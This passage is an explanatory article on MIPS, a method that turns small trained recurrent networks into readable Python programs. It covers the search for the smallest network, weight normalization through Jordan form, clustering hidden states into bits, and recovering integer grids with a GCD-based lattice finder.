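# Converting small trained recurrent networks into Python code

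## What does it mean to turn a trained recurrent network into a program?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. It learns its rule from examples, as a training procedure adjusts its weights, the constants inside it, until its outputs match the right answers. On an exact task such as adding binary numbers, a small RNN can get every test case right, but its method is encoded in a few dozen decimal numbers that a reader can't interpret. Converting the network into a program means recovering that method as a few lines of ordinary code, which a person can read, run and check without the network.

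The main automatic method is MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work inside, and program synthesis is the automatic writing of programs. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) introduced MIPS in a February preprint, *Opening the AI black box*, and published a revised version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), in the journal *Entropy* that December. The group hopes to work toward AI systems that people can prove safe, a much harder problem than simple tasks such as adding bits.

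### The two equations

Every RNN in the MIPS work has the same form:

```
h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i)
y_i = g(h_i)
```

Here x_i is the input at step i, h_i is the hidden state after that step, and y_i is the output. The update function f computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current input, and the output function g computes the output from the hidden state. The hidden state starts at zero. Since f and g stay the same at every step, the network already has the structure of a program with a loop. The variable h is carried from one pass to the next, and f and g are the body of the loop. The program still lacks a readable description of what f and g compute.

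Both functions are themselves small networks built from two kinds of operation. An affine map only multiplies by constants and adds, as in Wh + Vx + b, where W and V are grids of constants and b is a list of them. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The networks include ReLUs because stacking affine maps only produces another affine map, and some very simple functions are not affine.

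Binary addition contains one. Two bit strings enter position by position, starting from the lowest, and the only thing to remember from earlier positions is whether there is a carry. Let s be the number of ones among the two incoming bits and the old carry, so that s is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The new carry is then 0, 0, 1 or 1. Those four values do not lie on a straight line, so no affine map of s produces them. Two ReLUs are enough:

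```
new carry  = ReLU(s - 1) - ReLU(s - 2)
output bit = s - 2 × (new carry)
```

With s = 3, for instance, the new carry is 2 − 1 = 1 and the output bit is 3 − 2 = 1.

Training rarely produces a solution as tidy as that hand-made one. Michaud and colleagues report that the weights of their trained networks typically look random. A great many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, and the random starting point determines which one training finds.

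### Addition as a finite state machine

The carry is either 0 or 1, so the whole of binary addition fits in a small table.

| Carry so far | Both input bits are 0 | One of them is 1 | Both are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | write 0, carry 0 | write 1, carry 0 | write 0, carry 1 |
| 1 | write 1, carry 0 | write 0, carry 1 | write 1, carry 1 |

This is a finite state machine, which has finitely many states, a starting state, and a fixed table that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. To add 3 and 1, the machine reads them lowest bit first, as 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. In the first position both bits are 1, so it writes 0 and carries 1. In the second position one bit is 1 and there is a carry, so it does the same. In the third it writes the carried 1. The result is 0, 0, 1, which is 4. The same table works for numbers of any length.

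An RNN of the form above needs four states for this task, though the table has only two rows. The output function g takes only the hidden state as input, so the hidden state must hold both the output bit and the carry. When Michaud and colleagues plotted about 10,000 hidden states from a network trained on addition, the points fell into four tight clusters, which they interpreted as the four combinations of output bit and carry bit.

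It isn't obvious that this should happen. With discrete inputs of limited length, any RNN is technically a finite state machine, because it can reach only finitely many hidden states. But a pair of ten-bit strings has about 1.4 million possible beginnings, counting lengths from one position to all ten. A network could in principle give each beginning its own hidden state, and the resulting table would only be a list of those beginnings.

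Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, observed the collapse into a few states during training. They trained an RNN on all sequences up to length 10 to compute parity, which is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. A two-state machine can do this. They repeatedly extracted a machine from the RNN as it trained, counting two input sequences as one state when they led to the same hidden state. At first the machine grew into a complete tree, with a separate branch for every training sequence. Right when the training error reached zero, states began to merge until only finitely many remained, and the network became accurate on long sequences too. In a test of this kind, the error also went to zero on sequences up to length 10,000.

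Their explanation relies on g being continuous. Suppose two sequences require the same outputs whatever comes next, and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the other's hidden state closer to the first's then also moves its output towards the right answer, so merging the two states is often the quickest way to reduce the error. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every possible future output. The theory predicts merging only when there is enough data and the initial weights are small enough, so training often produces a clean finite state machine but isn't guaranteed to.

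### Programming by example

Computer scientists call this kind of task programming by example. The user supplies inputs with their correct outputs, without describing the rule, and wants a program that fits them. Many existing methods search through candidate programs until one reproduces the examples, but the number of candidates grows rapidly as programs get longer. The other common option is to show the examples to a large language model, which was trained on an enormous amount of human code and may recognise the pattern.

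With MIPS, the finding happens during training. Gradient descent, a long series of small changes to the weights that each reduce the error a little, arrives at a network that does the task, and extraction then reads the algorithm out of it. No human code goes in, so the method could in principle turn up an algorithm that nobody has written before. (Its binary adder is the ordinary schoolbook one.)

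MIPS does some searching, although Michaud and colleagues call the approach search-free. It tries many network sizes before choosing one, and at the end it searches for some of its formulas by brute force. But it searches for one formula at a time, with the loop and the variables already in place, which is a far smaller problem than searching for a whole program.

E. M. Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can identify every computable function from input-output examples alone, however many examples it receives. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) builds on this theorem and proposes training on recordings of each action that an expert program takes. MIPS, by contrast, has only the inputs and outputs. Gold's theorem is about the whole class of computable functions, so it doesn't rule out learning addition from examples. But a network that gets a thousand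 sums right can still get the next one wrong, and a person can inspect a short program for that kind of fault.

### Thirty years of extracting automata

The idea of extracting a finite state machine (or finite automaton) from a trained RNN dates from the early 1990s. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues trained small networks to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s. They cut each neuron's range into q equal parts, which divides the space of hidden states into boxes, and treated each box the network visited as a state. They then recorded which box each input symbol led to and merged the redundant states with a standard algorithm. In one test, the right answers came from a random ten-state machine that the researchers had deliberately not looked at. The trained networks usually misclassified under 1% of the 65,535 strings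 up to length 15. The correct ten-state machine extracted from them makes no errors on strings of any length, because it has none of the small inaccuracies that can build up in a network over a long string. Watrous and Kuhn (1991) demonstrated another extraction method around the same time in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. A weakness of dividing the space into boxes is that different values of q give different machines from the same network. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) aimed for the smallest q whose machine still fit the training data.

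The number of boxes also grows quickly. Cutting each of 50 neurons in half gives 2^50 boxes. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoids this by using L*, a classical algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. The first checks whether a given string belongs to the language, which can be answered by running the network. The second checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample. To answer the second kind, the method compares the proposed automaton with a very coarse division of the hidden states, and makes the division finer only where a real input to the network shows that it is too coarse. On networks trained on random ten-state languages, this mostly produced automata of ten or eleven states within 30 seconds. On the same networks, the box method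 often produced more than 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds. The queries also exposed faulty networks, including one that accepted "25.net" despite scoring 100% on both training and test data for recognising simple email addresses.

This line of work continues. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, list several later extensions of both the query method and the clustering of hidden states. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, returned to clustering to build machines that inflect real words. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count the 1990s papers as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability.

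### From a table to variables and formulas

An extracted automaton is exact but hard to read. For example, the four-state adder has states labelled q1 to q4 and four possible pairs of input bits, so its table has sixteen entries. None of them marks the carry, so a reader has to work out which states hold one, such as q2 and q4.

Whole numbers make this much worse. One of the MIPS tasks is to output the sum of the last two numbers in a list. If each number can take 100 values, a hidden state that stores both of them has 10,000 possible values, and the transition table has a million entries, even though the rule is just "add the current number to the previous one".

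A table also covers only the states somebody has put in it. Weiss and colleagues ran into this with balanced parentheses, where a string is valid if every opening bracket has its closing partner. Each automaton their method proposed was right up to some fixed depth of nesting, and each counterexample raised the depth by one, up to eight. A program with a single integer variable, which goes up at every opening bracket and down at every closing one, could handle any depth. (MIPS failed on its own version of the parentheses task, so that is an advantage of programs in general and no credit to MIPS.)

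MIPS added variables and formulas. It factors the hidden states into bits or integers and writes the transitions as formulas over them. In the adder, the four clusters become two bits, a and b, where b is the carry. *Weights to Code* (2026), which pursues the same goal for transformers, credits MIPS with pioneering this kind of extraction for RNNs.

The method first trains RNNs of different sizes to find the smallest one that does the task perfectly. It then simplifies that network by putting the weights in a standard form, which leaves the behaviour exactly or very nearly unchanged. Next, it extracts a finite state machine by finding clusters or a regular grid among the hidden states and labelling each point with bits or whole numbers. Finally, it uses symbolic regression to search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables for f and g, and inserts those formulas into a Python template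 that contains the loop.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 small tasks over lists of bits or integers, and it produced a fully correct program for 32 of them. They had excluded every task that their RNNs could not learn to 100% accuracy, so for each of the other 30, a network did the task perfectly in testing but MIPS did not produce a fully correct program from it.

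## How is the network trained and simplified before extraction?

MIPS looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly, because a smaller network is less able to use a roundabout method and its algorithm should be easier to read. Before extraction, MIPS rewrites the network's weights in a simpler form.

### The search for the smallest network

Five whole numbers determine the size of a network. One is n, the length of the hidden state. The others are the widths w_f and w_g and the depths d_f and d_g of the small networks that compute f and g. Width is the number of ReLUs in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The last layer is always affine, so depth 1 means no ReLUs and depth 2 means one layer of ReLUs followed by an affine map. *Opening the AI Black Box* allows n up to 128, widths up to 256 and depths up to 3, which gives 128 × 256 × 3 × 256 × 3 = 75,497,472 combinations.

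The researchers ranked all the combinations in one list to decide which of two networks is smaller. Networks with a lower d_g come first, and ties are broken by lower d_f, n, w_g and w_f, in that order. By this ranking, an affine network with 128 hidden numbers is simpler than a network with one hidden number and one ReLU. This notion of simplicity is debatable but sensible here, because affine maps are by far the easiest to turn into formulas.

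The list has 75 million networks, too many to train them all, so MIPS searches it. It starts at position 65,536, which is the affine network with two hidden numbers, and trains that network from five different random starting points (seeds). If none reaches 100% accuracy on a test batch of 65,536 examples, MIPS multiplies the position by 2^(1/4), about 1.19, and tries again. About forty such jumps reach the end of the list. After the first success, MIPS switches to binary search, halving the remaining range each time, to find the lowest position that works. This search also reaches networks with a single hidden number and no ReLUs, which are below the starting position.

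Each training run takes 10,000 or 20,000 steps, depending on the task, with 4,096 examples per step. It uses Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, and measures the error with this loss, where x is the network's output and y is the right answer:

```
loss = ½ log(1 + (x − y)²)
```

For small errors, the logarithmic loss is almost the same as the more usual half squared error. For large errors it grows far more slowly, so an error of 100 gives a loss of about 4.6 instead of 5,000. On a task such as summing seven numbers, early guesses can easily be off by that much, and with squared error a few large errors would dominate the training. The researchers found that the logarithm made training more stable.

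The "100% accuracy" evidently applies to rounded outputs. The search found an affine network for bitwise OR, which is 1 if at least one of two bits is 1, but no affine map computes OR exactly. The best affine fit gives 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 when zero, one or two of the bits are 1, and these round to the correct 0, 1 and 1. The loss in the published table is 0.0303, exactly what errors of 0.25 produce.

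The result also isn't guaranteed to be the smallest network possible. Binary search assumes that if one position in the list works, every later one does too, but random starting points can make this false. For binary addition, the search found a network with a layer of four ReLUs. The hand-made adder described earlier needs only three: two for the carry and one to pass the sum s through the layer.

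Still, many of the sizes make sense. For outputting the item from k steps back, the search found n = k + 1, since the hidden state has to hold the current item and the k before it. Summing the last k numbers took n = k. The article counts 16 tasks that need only one hidden number, but its table lists 17. The largest n was 81, for dithering, which turns a row of grey pixels into black and white ones while keeping the running total of brightness about the same. Other sizes seem to reflect difficulty in training. Keeping a running total modulo 8 took 67 hidden numbers, although a program needs only one variable.

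### Why the weights look random

Only f and g use the hidden state. If f writes it in a scrambled form and g undoes the scrambling, the outputs don't change, so training doesn't favor the unscrambled form.

Suppose f is affine, so that f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b. Write g as G(Uh + c), where Uh + c is the first affine step and G is whatever comes after it. Now take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect can be undone by another matrix, A⁻¹, and replace every hidden state h by h′ = Ah. The network behaves exactly as before if its weights become:

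```
W′ = A W A⁻¹
V′ = A V
b′ = A b
U′ = U A⁻¹
c′ = c
```

To see why, put A⁻¹h′ in place of the old hidden state and multiply the whole update by A:

```
new h′ = A (W A⁻¹ h′ + V x + b) = W′ h′ + V′ x + b′
```

The first step of g now computes U′h′ + c. Since U′h′ = UA⁻¹Ah = Uh, G receives the same numbers as before and every output stays the same.

The starting state is zero, so multiplying it by A leaves it unchanged. (Both versions of the paper misprint W′ as its inverse in this derivation.) A has n² entries, so a network with six hidden numbers has 36 degrees of freedom that don't affect its outputs.

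A shift register shows how much this can hide. It is a row of slots in which every item moves along one place at each step. To output the previous input, two slots are enough:

```
W = [ 0  1 ]     V = [ 0 ]     U = [ 1  0 ]
    [ 0  0 ]         [ 1 ]
```

The new input goes into the bottom slot, the old content of the bottom slot moves to the top, and the output is the top slot. Scrambling this with the matrix A whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1) gives:

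```
W′ = [ −2  4 ]     V′ = [ 1 ]     U′ = [ 1  −1 ]
     [ −1  2 ]          [ 1 ]
```

On the inputs 3, 5, 4, the hidden states are now (3, 3), (11, 8) and (14, 9). The outputs are 0, 3 and 5, which is correct, but the weights no longer look like a memory. A trained network's weights don't look like one either, and they are long decimals instead of whole numbers.

The same scrambling is possible when f contains ReLUs, by applying A to its last layer and A⁻¹ to the part of its first layer that takes the hidden state as input. But no single matrix W describes the update in that case, so MIPS uses the W it computes by ignoring the ReLUs.

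### The five normalizers

MIPS applies five normalizers in a fixed order. In the MIT master's thesis *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Liao (2024) describes working out the symmetries and devising the algorithms that exploit them.

The first normalizer, whitening, removes differences of scale and correlations between the hidden numbers. MIPS runs the training data through the network, collects all the hidden states and computes their covariance matrix C without subtracting the mean. It then replaces h by C^(−1/2)h, which turns the covariance matrix into the identity, except in directions with a covariance below 0.1, which it leaves unchanged. Whitening serves only to make the arithmetic of the next normalizer more reliable, and that normalizer then undoes it.

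The second puts W into Jordan normal form. Ideally W would be diagonal, with zeros off the main diagonal, because each hidden number would then depend only on its own old value and the input. The diagonal entries would be the eigenvalues of W. But some matrices, including the shift register's, have no diagonal form. Both of the shift register's eigenvalues are zero, so its diagonal form would be all zeros, and a network with W = 0 keeps no information from earlier inputs.

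Every square matrix has a Jordan normal form, which is diagonal except that a 1 may appear just above the diagonal, between two equal eigenvalues. It consists of blocks λI + S, where λ is the repeated eigenvalue, I is the identity and S is a shift matrix like the register's W. As Liao explains, each block corresponds to a chain of directions. Applying W − λI turns each direction in the chain into the one before it, and the first into zero. The scrambled register has λ = 0, and its W′ sends (0, 1) to (4, 2) and (4, 2) to (0, 0). With (4, 2) and (0, 1) as the new axes, W′ becomes the plain shift matrix again.

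Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case they come in pairs a ± bi. MIPS replaces each pair with a real block with rows (a, −b) and (b, a), which rotates and stretches the plane. In a benchmark task that simulates a weight on a spring, the update is a 60-degree rotation in suitable coordinates. Its block contains 0.5 and 0.866, so the normalized weights of a correct network need not be whole numbers.

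### Why the Jordan step needs a tolerance

Training never produces an exact shift matrix, and Jordan form reacts badly to small errors. *Opening the AI Black Box* illustrates this with a register that has one stray weight, δ:

```
W = [ 0  1 ]
    [ δ  0 ]
```

If δ is exactly 0, W is already in Jordan form. For any other δ the eigenvalues are √δ and −√δ. They differ, so the exact Jordan form is diagonal, and the change of coordinates is a matrix T that depends on √δ:

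```
W = T [ √δ   0  ] T⁻¹     with   T = [ 1    1  ]
      [ 0   −√δ ]                    [ √δ  −√δ ]
```

When δ = 0.0001, the diagonal entries are 0.01 and −0.01, and T⁻¹ has entries as large as 50. The register has become two separate numbers, each of which shrinks to a hundredth of its size at every step, and the previous input is what remains after two much larger quantities cancel. The network behaves as it did before, but the two-slot memory is no longer recognisable. More precise arithmetic doesn't help, because the exact answer jumps when δ reaches zero.

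MIPS therefore computes an approximate Jordan form with a tolerance of 0.7, so that a small δ is treated as zero. MIPS first groups eigenvalues that lie within 0.7 of each other and replaces each group by its average. It then builds the chains, and when it looks for directions that a matrix sends to zero, it also accepts those that the matrix shrinks to less than 0.7 of their length. In the 2×2 example, the grouping is the stricter test, because √δ and −√δ are within 0.7 of each other only if δ is below about 0.12.

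A tolerance of roughly 0.7 is loose but makes sense because small errors in W can cause much larger errors in its eigenvalues, especially with longer registers. The derivation doesn't single out that exact number. For example, recalling the item from five steps back takes a register with six slots. A stray weight of only 0.001 in the bottom left corner of its W moves all six eigenvalues from zero onto a circle of radius 0.32. Opposite eigenvalues are then 0.63 apart, just within the tolerance.

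The drawback is that MIPS can merge eigenvalues that are genuinely different, such as 1 and 0.5. This is probably rare on tasks over whole numbers, since a memory slot has eigenvalue 0 and a running total has eigenvalue 1. A wrong merge can lead to a badly chosen T, but that only makes the weights harder to read, because any invertible T leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

### From Jordan form to whole numbers

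Jordan form still leaves some freedom in the choice of coordinates, which the third normalizer removes. It uses an upper triangular Toeplitz matrix, which has zeros below the diagonal and the same value all along each diagonal, as in the 2×2 matrix with rows (p, q) and (0, p). Changing coordinates within a Jordan block by such a matrix changes V but not W. MIPS picks the Toeplitz matrix that turns one column of V into a single 1 with zeros elsewhere, so that the corresponding input enters the block at only one place. The calculation divides by the bottom entry of that column, so MIPS chooses the column whose bottom entry has the largest absolute value, and skips the step if that value is 0.0001 or less.

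For the scrambled register, these two normalizers recover the original exactly. In the table, a semicolon separates the rows of W.

| Stage | W | V | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original register | (0, 1; 0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Scrambled by A | (−2, 4; −1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| After Jordan form | (0, 1; 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.5) | (2, −1) |
| After Toeplitz, with p = 2 and q = −1 | (0, 1; 0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

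After the Jordan step, the top slot holds a mixture of the previous and current inputs, so U has to subtract the current input back out. The Toeplitz step separates the two inputs.

The fourth normalizer, de-biasing, removes constants that have no effect beyond the current step. In the register, W discards the top slot at every update. If training has left a bias of 5 there, the top slot always holds the previous input plus 5, and g has to subtract 5 to get the right output. MIPS sets that part of b to zero and adjusts c to match. It does this for every direction that W sends to zero or close to it (the cut-off is a factor of 0.1).

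Finally, MIPS rounds every weight and bias that lies within 0.01 of a whole number. On some simple tasks, this turns all the weights into whole numbers. Whitening, Jordan form and Toeplitz only change coordinates, but rounding changes the function the network computes, which should often improve it. If a network keeps a running total and multiplies it by 1.004 at each step when it should multiply by 1, the first number's contribution to the total is about 4% too large after ten steps. Rounding removes this error, but it would introduce one if 1.004 were the right value.

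According to *Opening the AI Black Box*, the normalizers greatly simplified some of the final programs, including one that sums the last five numbers, and sometimes determined whether MIPS succeeded.

### Which function contains the ReLUs?

The preprint and the journal article describe the networks that the search found differently. In the preprint's table, f is affine for 61 of the 62 tasks and any ReLUs are in g. Liao prints the same table. The journal's table swaps the entries for f and g, so f is affine for 24 tasks and contains ReLUs for the other 38. The hidden sizes and losses are the same in both tables, so the networks are presumably the same but labeled differently.

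The journal's version appears to be the right one. The clearest evidence is running parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd). Both tables give this network one hidden number and a single layer of two ReLUs. If those ReLUs were in g, the update would be h_new = wh + vx + b, with w, v and b all single numbers. Over ten input bits, some bits would then push the final h up and the others would push it down. Start with only the second kind switched on, switch them off one at a time, and then switch on the first kind one at a time. The final h rises at each of the ten changes, and the parity flips each time too. So g would have to switch between 0 and 1 ten times as h increases. But a function built from two ReLUs has at most three straight pieces, so it can cross the halfway mark at most three times. (If w is 0, h depends only on the latest bit, which is no use either.)

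With the ReLUs in f, two are exactly enough:

```
new parity = ReLU(h + x) − 2 × ReLU(h + x − 1)
```

The extracted programs are consistent with this. The running parity program does its nonlinear work in the update and outputs the variable unchanged. Finding the absolute difference between the last two numbers is the only exception in both tables. In the journal, the network for this task has an affine f and ReLUs in g, and its program likewise has an affine update and takes the absolute value only in the output. The ranking mostly fits too, because it puts a lower d_g ahead of a lower d_f, so the search should add ReLUs to f before adding any to g. Only the absolute-difference network doesn't follow that order.

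The mix-up matters for the normalizers because W would be the network's true update matrix on nearly every task if the preprint's table were right, but it is on only 24 tasks according to the journal's figures. For the other 38, the W that MIPS puts into Jordan form comes from f with its ReLUs removed, so a simple W may reveal little about what the network does.

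## How are continuous hidden states turned into bits and integers?

After simplification, a network's hidden states are still lists of decimals, and two states that mean the same thing can differ slightly. The inputs and outputs in the MIPS tasks are already bits or integers. MIPS replaces the hidden states with bits if they form tight clusters, and with tuples of integers if they lie on a regular grid.

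### Why the states cluster

The adder's four clusters are exactly as many as the task needs, although pairs of ten-bit strings can produce 1,398,100 different input histories. Two histories are equivalent if they require the same output now and the same outputs later, whatever inputs follow. The adder has four classes of equivalent histories, one for each combination of output bit and carry. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates with parity, a finite state machine can do a task exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such machine has one state for each class.

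*The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (Casey, 1996) proves that if an RNN is to perform a finite-state computation robustly, meaning despite a little noise, it must organize its hidden states to mimic the smallest machine for the job. The network need not be the smallest machine itself. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN means discrete-time recurrent neural network) gives the conditions. Each state of the machine has its own region in the space of hidden states. The regions don't overlap, and each has some room inside, so a slightly disturbed hidden state can stay in its region. A given input must send all points of one region into the same next region.

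Ginn and colleagues used the last condition to test clusters. When the same input often sent points from one cluster to different places, they split the cluster and checked again.

The hand-made adder can show what "room inside" means. Its carry rule was ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2), where s is the old carry plus the two input bits. Suppose noise has turned an old carry of 0 into 0.1, and one input bit is 1. Then s is 1.1 and the new carry is 0.1, so the error survives. A steeper version with the same number of ReLUs removes it:

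```
new carry = 2 × ReLU(s − 1.25) − 2 × ReLU(s − 1.75)
```

This is exactly 0 for any s up to 1.25 and exactly 1 for any s of 1.75 or more. Any stored carry within 0.25 of the correct value therefore produces an exactly correct carry at the next step.

An affine update can't correct an error that pushes one state towards another. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) proves this by considering a sequence of inputs that returns every state to itself, such as two 1s in the parity task. If the combined update is affine and leaves two states fixed, it also leaves the difference between them unchanged, so an error in that direction stays the same size. A nonlinear update can keep both states fixed and still shrink the errors around them.

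Their experiments support this. They trained networks on sequences of up to 60 steps to track the order of three shuffled objects. A single-layer RNN with ReLUs was still at least 90% accurate after 1,000 steps, the longest test, while the same network without a nonlinearity (an affine network) never learned the task. After the researchers added noise to the hidden states of two other nonlinear networks, the error shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. Some other affine networks worked for hundreds of steps, because small errors take time to build up. The lists in the MIPS benchmark have only 10 or 20 items, so errors in its affine networks have little time to grow.

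Casey's theorem guarantees separate regions but not tight clusters, and it allows several clusters inside one region. van Rossem and Saxe found many such redundant states. Their parity network generalized perfectly, but the machine they extracted from it had far more than two states. A standard algorithm reduced that machine to the correct two. According to their theory, two equivalent histories merge only if both are long enough, so short histories tend to keep their own states. Some pairs of longer histories may never come close enough during training to merge.

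At least one MIPS program has a redundancy of this kind. Bitwise AND needs two states, one for each output, but the MIPS program for it has two bits of memory and visits all four combinations. Three of them output 0 and behave identically from then on, so the program is longer than necessary, though still correct.

Not every RNN settles into clusters. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) reports that networks imitating random processes with hidden states first converge to a single fixed point during training and later develop stable orbits, which random input keeps going. The MIPS tasks are all deterministic, which makes them much better candidates for clustering.

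### Giving clusters bits

There are 2^b strings of b bits, so MIPS matches them with 2^b clusters. The correct assignment isn't known in advance, so MIPS tries all (2^b)! possibilities and keeps the one that leads to the shortest Python program.

| Bits | Clusters | Possible assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 |
| 4 | 16 | about 2 × 10^13 |

Only three of the adder's 24 assignments are really different, because swapping the two bits or exchanging 0 and 1 in either of them turns each assignment into eight equivalent ones. In the first, one bit records the output and the other records the carry. In the other two, one bit records whether the output and the carry differ, and the other records either the output or the carry.

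All three choices give a correct adder. If the two bits are the carry and the "differ" bit, the new carry is 1 when s is above 1, the new "differ" bit is 1 when s is 1 or 2, and the output is 1 when the two bits are different. If the two bits are the output and the carry, the program can print the output bit directly and the formulas are shorter, so MIPS ends up with the schoolbook carry even though it has no built-in concept of a carry.

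Program length is a sensible criterion, but trying every assignment is only feasible for very few bits. At a million assignments per second, searching all the assignments for four bits would take about eight months. The largest bit program in *Opening the AI Black Box* has three bits and computes the parity of the last three inputs. The parity of the last four inputs needs sixteen states, and MIPS did not solve it.

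In the adder, both bits can be read directly from the positions of the four clusters. The clusters form a parallelogram, and each pair of opposite sides corresponds to one bit, because changing that bit moves the hidden state by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the other bit is. The researchers found that the clusters looked more random in other networks, so MIPS can't rely on their positions.

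### Integers on a grid

Trying all assignments is infeasible for integers, because storing just two can take 10,000 states. MIPS instead uses the positions of the states, which are much more regular in this case.

When the researchers plotted the hidden states of a network that adds the last two numbers, the points lay on a skewed two-dimensional grid with many gaps. The gaps are there because not every pair of numbers came up in the data. The step that recovers the numbers is called the integer autoencoder, since it compresses each hidden state h into a tuple of integers k from which h can be rebuilt:

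```
h = A k + b
```

The columns of A are the basis vectors, which are the steps from one grid point to the next. The vector b is the position of the point labeled zero. (These are not the same A and b as in the normalizers.) MIPS starts with only the hidden states and has to find A, b and all the labels.

In one dimension this is easy. Take the hidden states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides all of them is 1.5. So the spacing is 1.5, and one possible offset is 0.2:

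```
{1.7, 3.2, 6.2, 7.7} = 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2
```

The point labelled 3, at 4.7, is missing from the data, but that doesn't matter. Working with gaps also cancels the offset, so it can be calculated at the end.

The offset isn't unique, since the labels 0, 1, 3, 4 with an offset of 1.7 work just as well. The direction of counting is arbitrary too. This explains some odd constants in the finished programs. The program that computes a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result. Presumably 884 was the largest total in the data and received the label 0.

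Euclid's algorithm finds the largest common divisor of two numbers. It divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger number with the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. For 55 and 45, the remainders are 10, 5 and 0, so the answer is 5. The algorithm also works for decimals that are multiples of a common step.

### The same idea in two dimensions

MIPS works with areas because vectors can't be divided by one another. Two vectors (p, q) and (r, t) span a parallelogram with area p × t − q × r, which can be negative depending on their order. On any grid, the area of every parallelogram with corners on the grid is a whole multiple of the area of the smallest possible cell. In higher dimensions, MIPS uses volumes instead. *Opening the AI Black Box* calls this method the GCD lattice finder, after the greatest common divisor.

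Here is an example with three hidden states, measured from a fourth one that serves as the origin:

```
y1 = (3.5, 1)     y2 = (5, 1)     y3 = (0.5, 1)
```

First, the method needs the area of the smallest cell. The three pairs give these areas:

```
y1 and y3:   3.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 =  3
y2 and y3:   5 × 1 − 1 × 0.5   =  4.5
y1 and y2:   3.5 × 1 − 1 × 5   = −1.5
```

The greatest common divisor of 3, 4.5 and 1.5 is 1.5, so that is the unit area.

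Next, it needs two vectors that span a cell of this size. It keeps y3 fixed and runs Euclid's algorithm on the other two areas, 4.5 and 3. At each division, it does to the vectors whatever it does to the areas:

```
4.5 − 1 × 3 = 1.5        y2 − 1 × y1       = (1.5, 0)
3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0          y1 − 2 × (1.5, 0) = (0.5, 1)
```

This works because area is linear in each vector, so the area spanned by y2 − y1 and y3 is the area spanned by y2 and y3 minus the area spanned by y1 and y3. The vectors y2 − y1 = (1.5, 0) and y3 = (0.5, 1) therefore span a cell with area 1.5 and form a basis for the grid. In this basis, the labels of y1, y2 and y3 are (2, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 1). For example, y1 = 2 × (1.5, 0) + 1 × (0.5, 1) = (3.5, 1).

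The algorithm also leaves over the vector (0.5, 1). Its area against y3 is zero, which means it lies on the same line as y3. In this example the two vectors are equal, so dropping the leftover one loses nothing.

In general, the leftover is r × y3 for some number r, and dropping it is safe only if r is a whole number. The cell formed by (1.5, 0) and the leftover has an area of 1.5 × r. Both vectors are whole-number combinations of the original data, so this area is a multiple of the unit area, 1.5. Therefore r is a whole number, and any point reachable with the leftover is also reachable with y3.

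This argument works only once the cell has reached the unit area. The paper gives a weaker reason for dropping the leftover, which is that it is a linear combination of the remaining vectors. The method drops it even if the cell is still too large, and that can lose information. For example, with the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), each of the first two forms a cell of area 2 with the third. Subtracting one of them from the other leaves (0, 1), which is half of (0, 2), and without it the remaining vectors reach only every second row of the grid. The unit area here is 1, so the method can detect that its cell is too large and continues with more data points. With thousands of hidden states, one of them will usually restore the missing step, but the method as described in the paper doesn't guarantee it.

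### Many bases for one grid

A grid has infinitely many bases. The ordinary square grid has the basis (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (3, 5) and (4, 7) also span a cell with area 1 and reach the same points. Multiplying a basis by any integer matrix with determinant 1 or −1 gives another basis for the same grid.

MIPS prefers short vectors. It repeatedly subtracts a whole multiple of one basis vector from another, as long as this makes the second one shorter:

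```
(4, 7) − 1 × (3, 5)  = (1, 2)
(3, 5) − 3 × (1, 2)  = (0, −1)
(1, 2) + 2 × (0, −1) = (1, 0)
```

None of these subtractions changes the area of the cell. The result is the usual basis, except that one direction is reversed.

The choice of basis determines which variables appear in the program. To add the last two numbers, a person would probably store both of them, but the MIPS program stores their sum and 99 minus the latest number. Both pairs of variables label the same grid, and the program is correct, but a reader has to work out what the second variable is for. For bits, MIPS compares the finished programs and keeps the shortest. For integers, it picks the shortest basis vectors, which depend on how the network happened to stretch the grid and may not give the simplest formulas.

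### Dealing with noise

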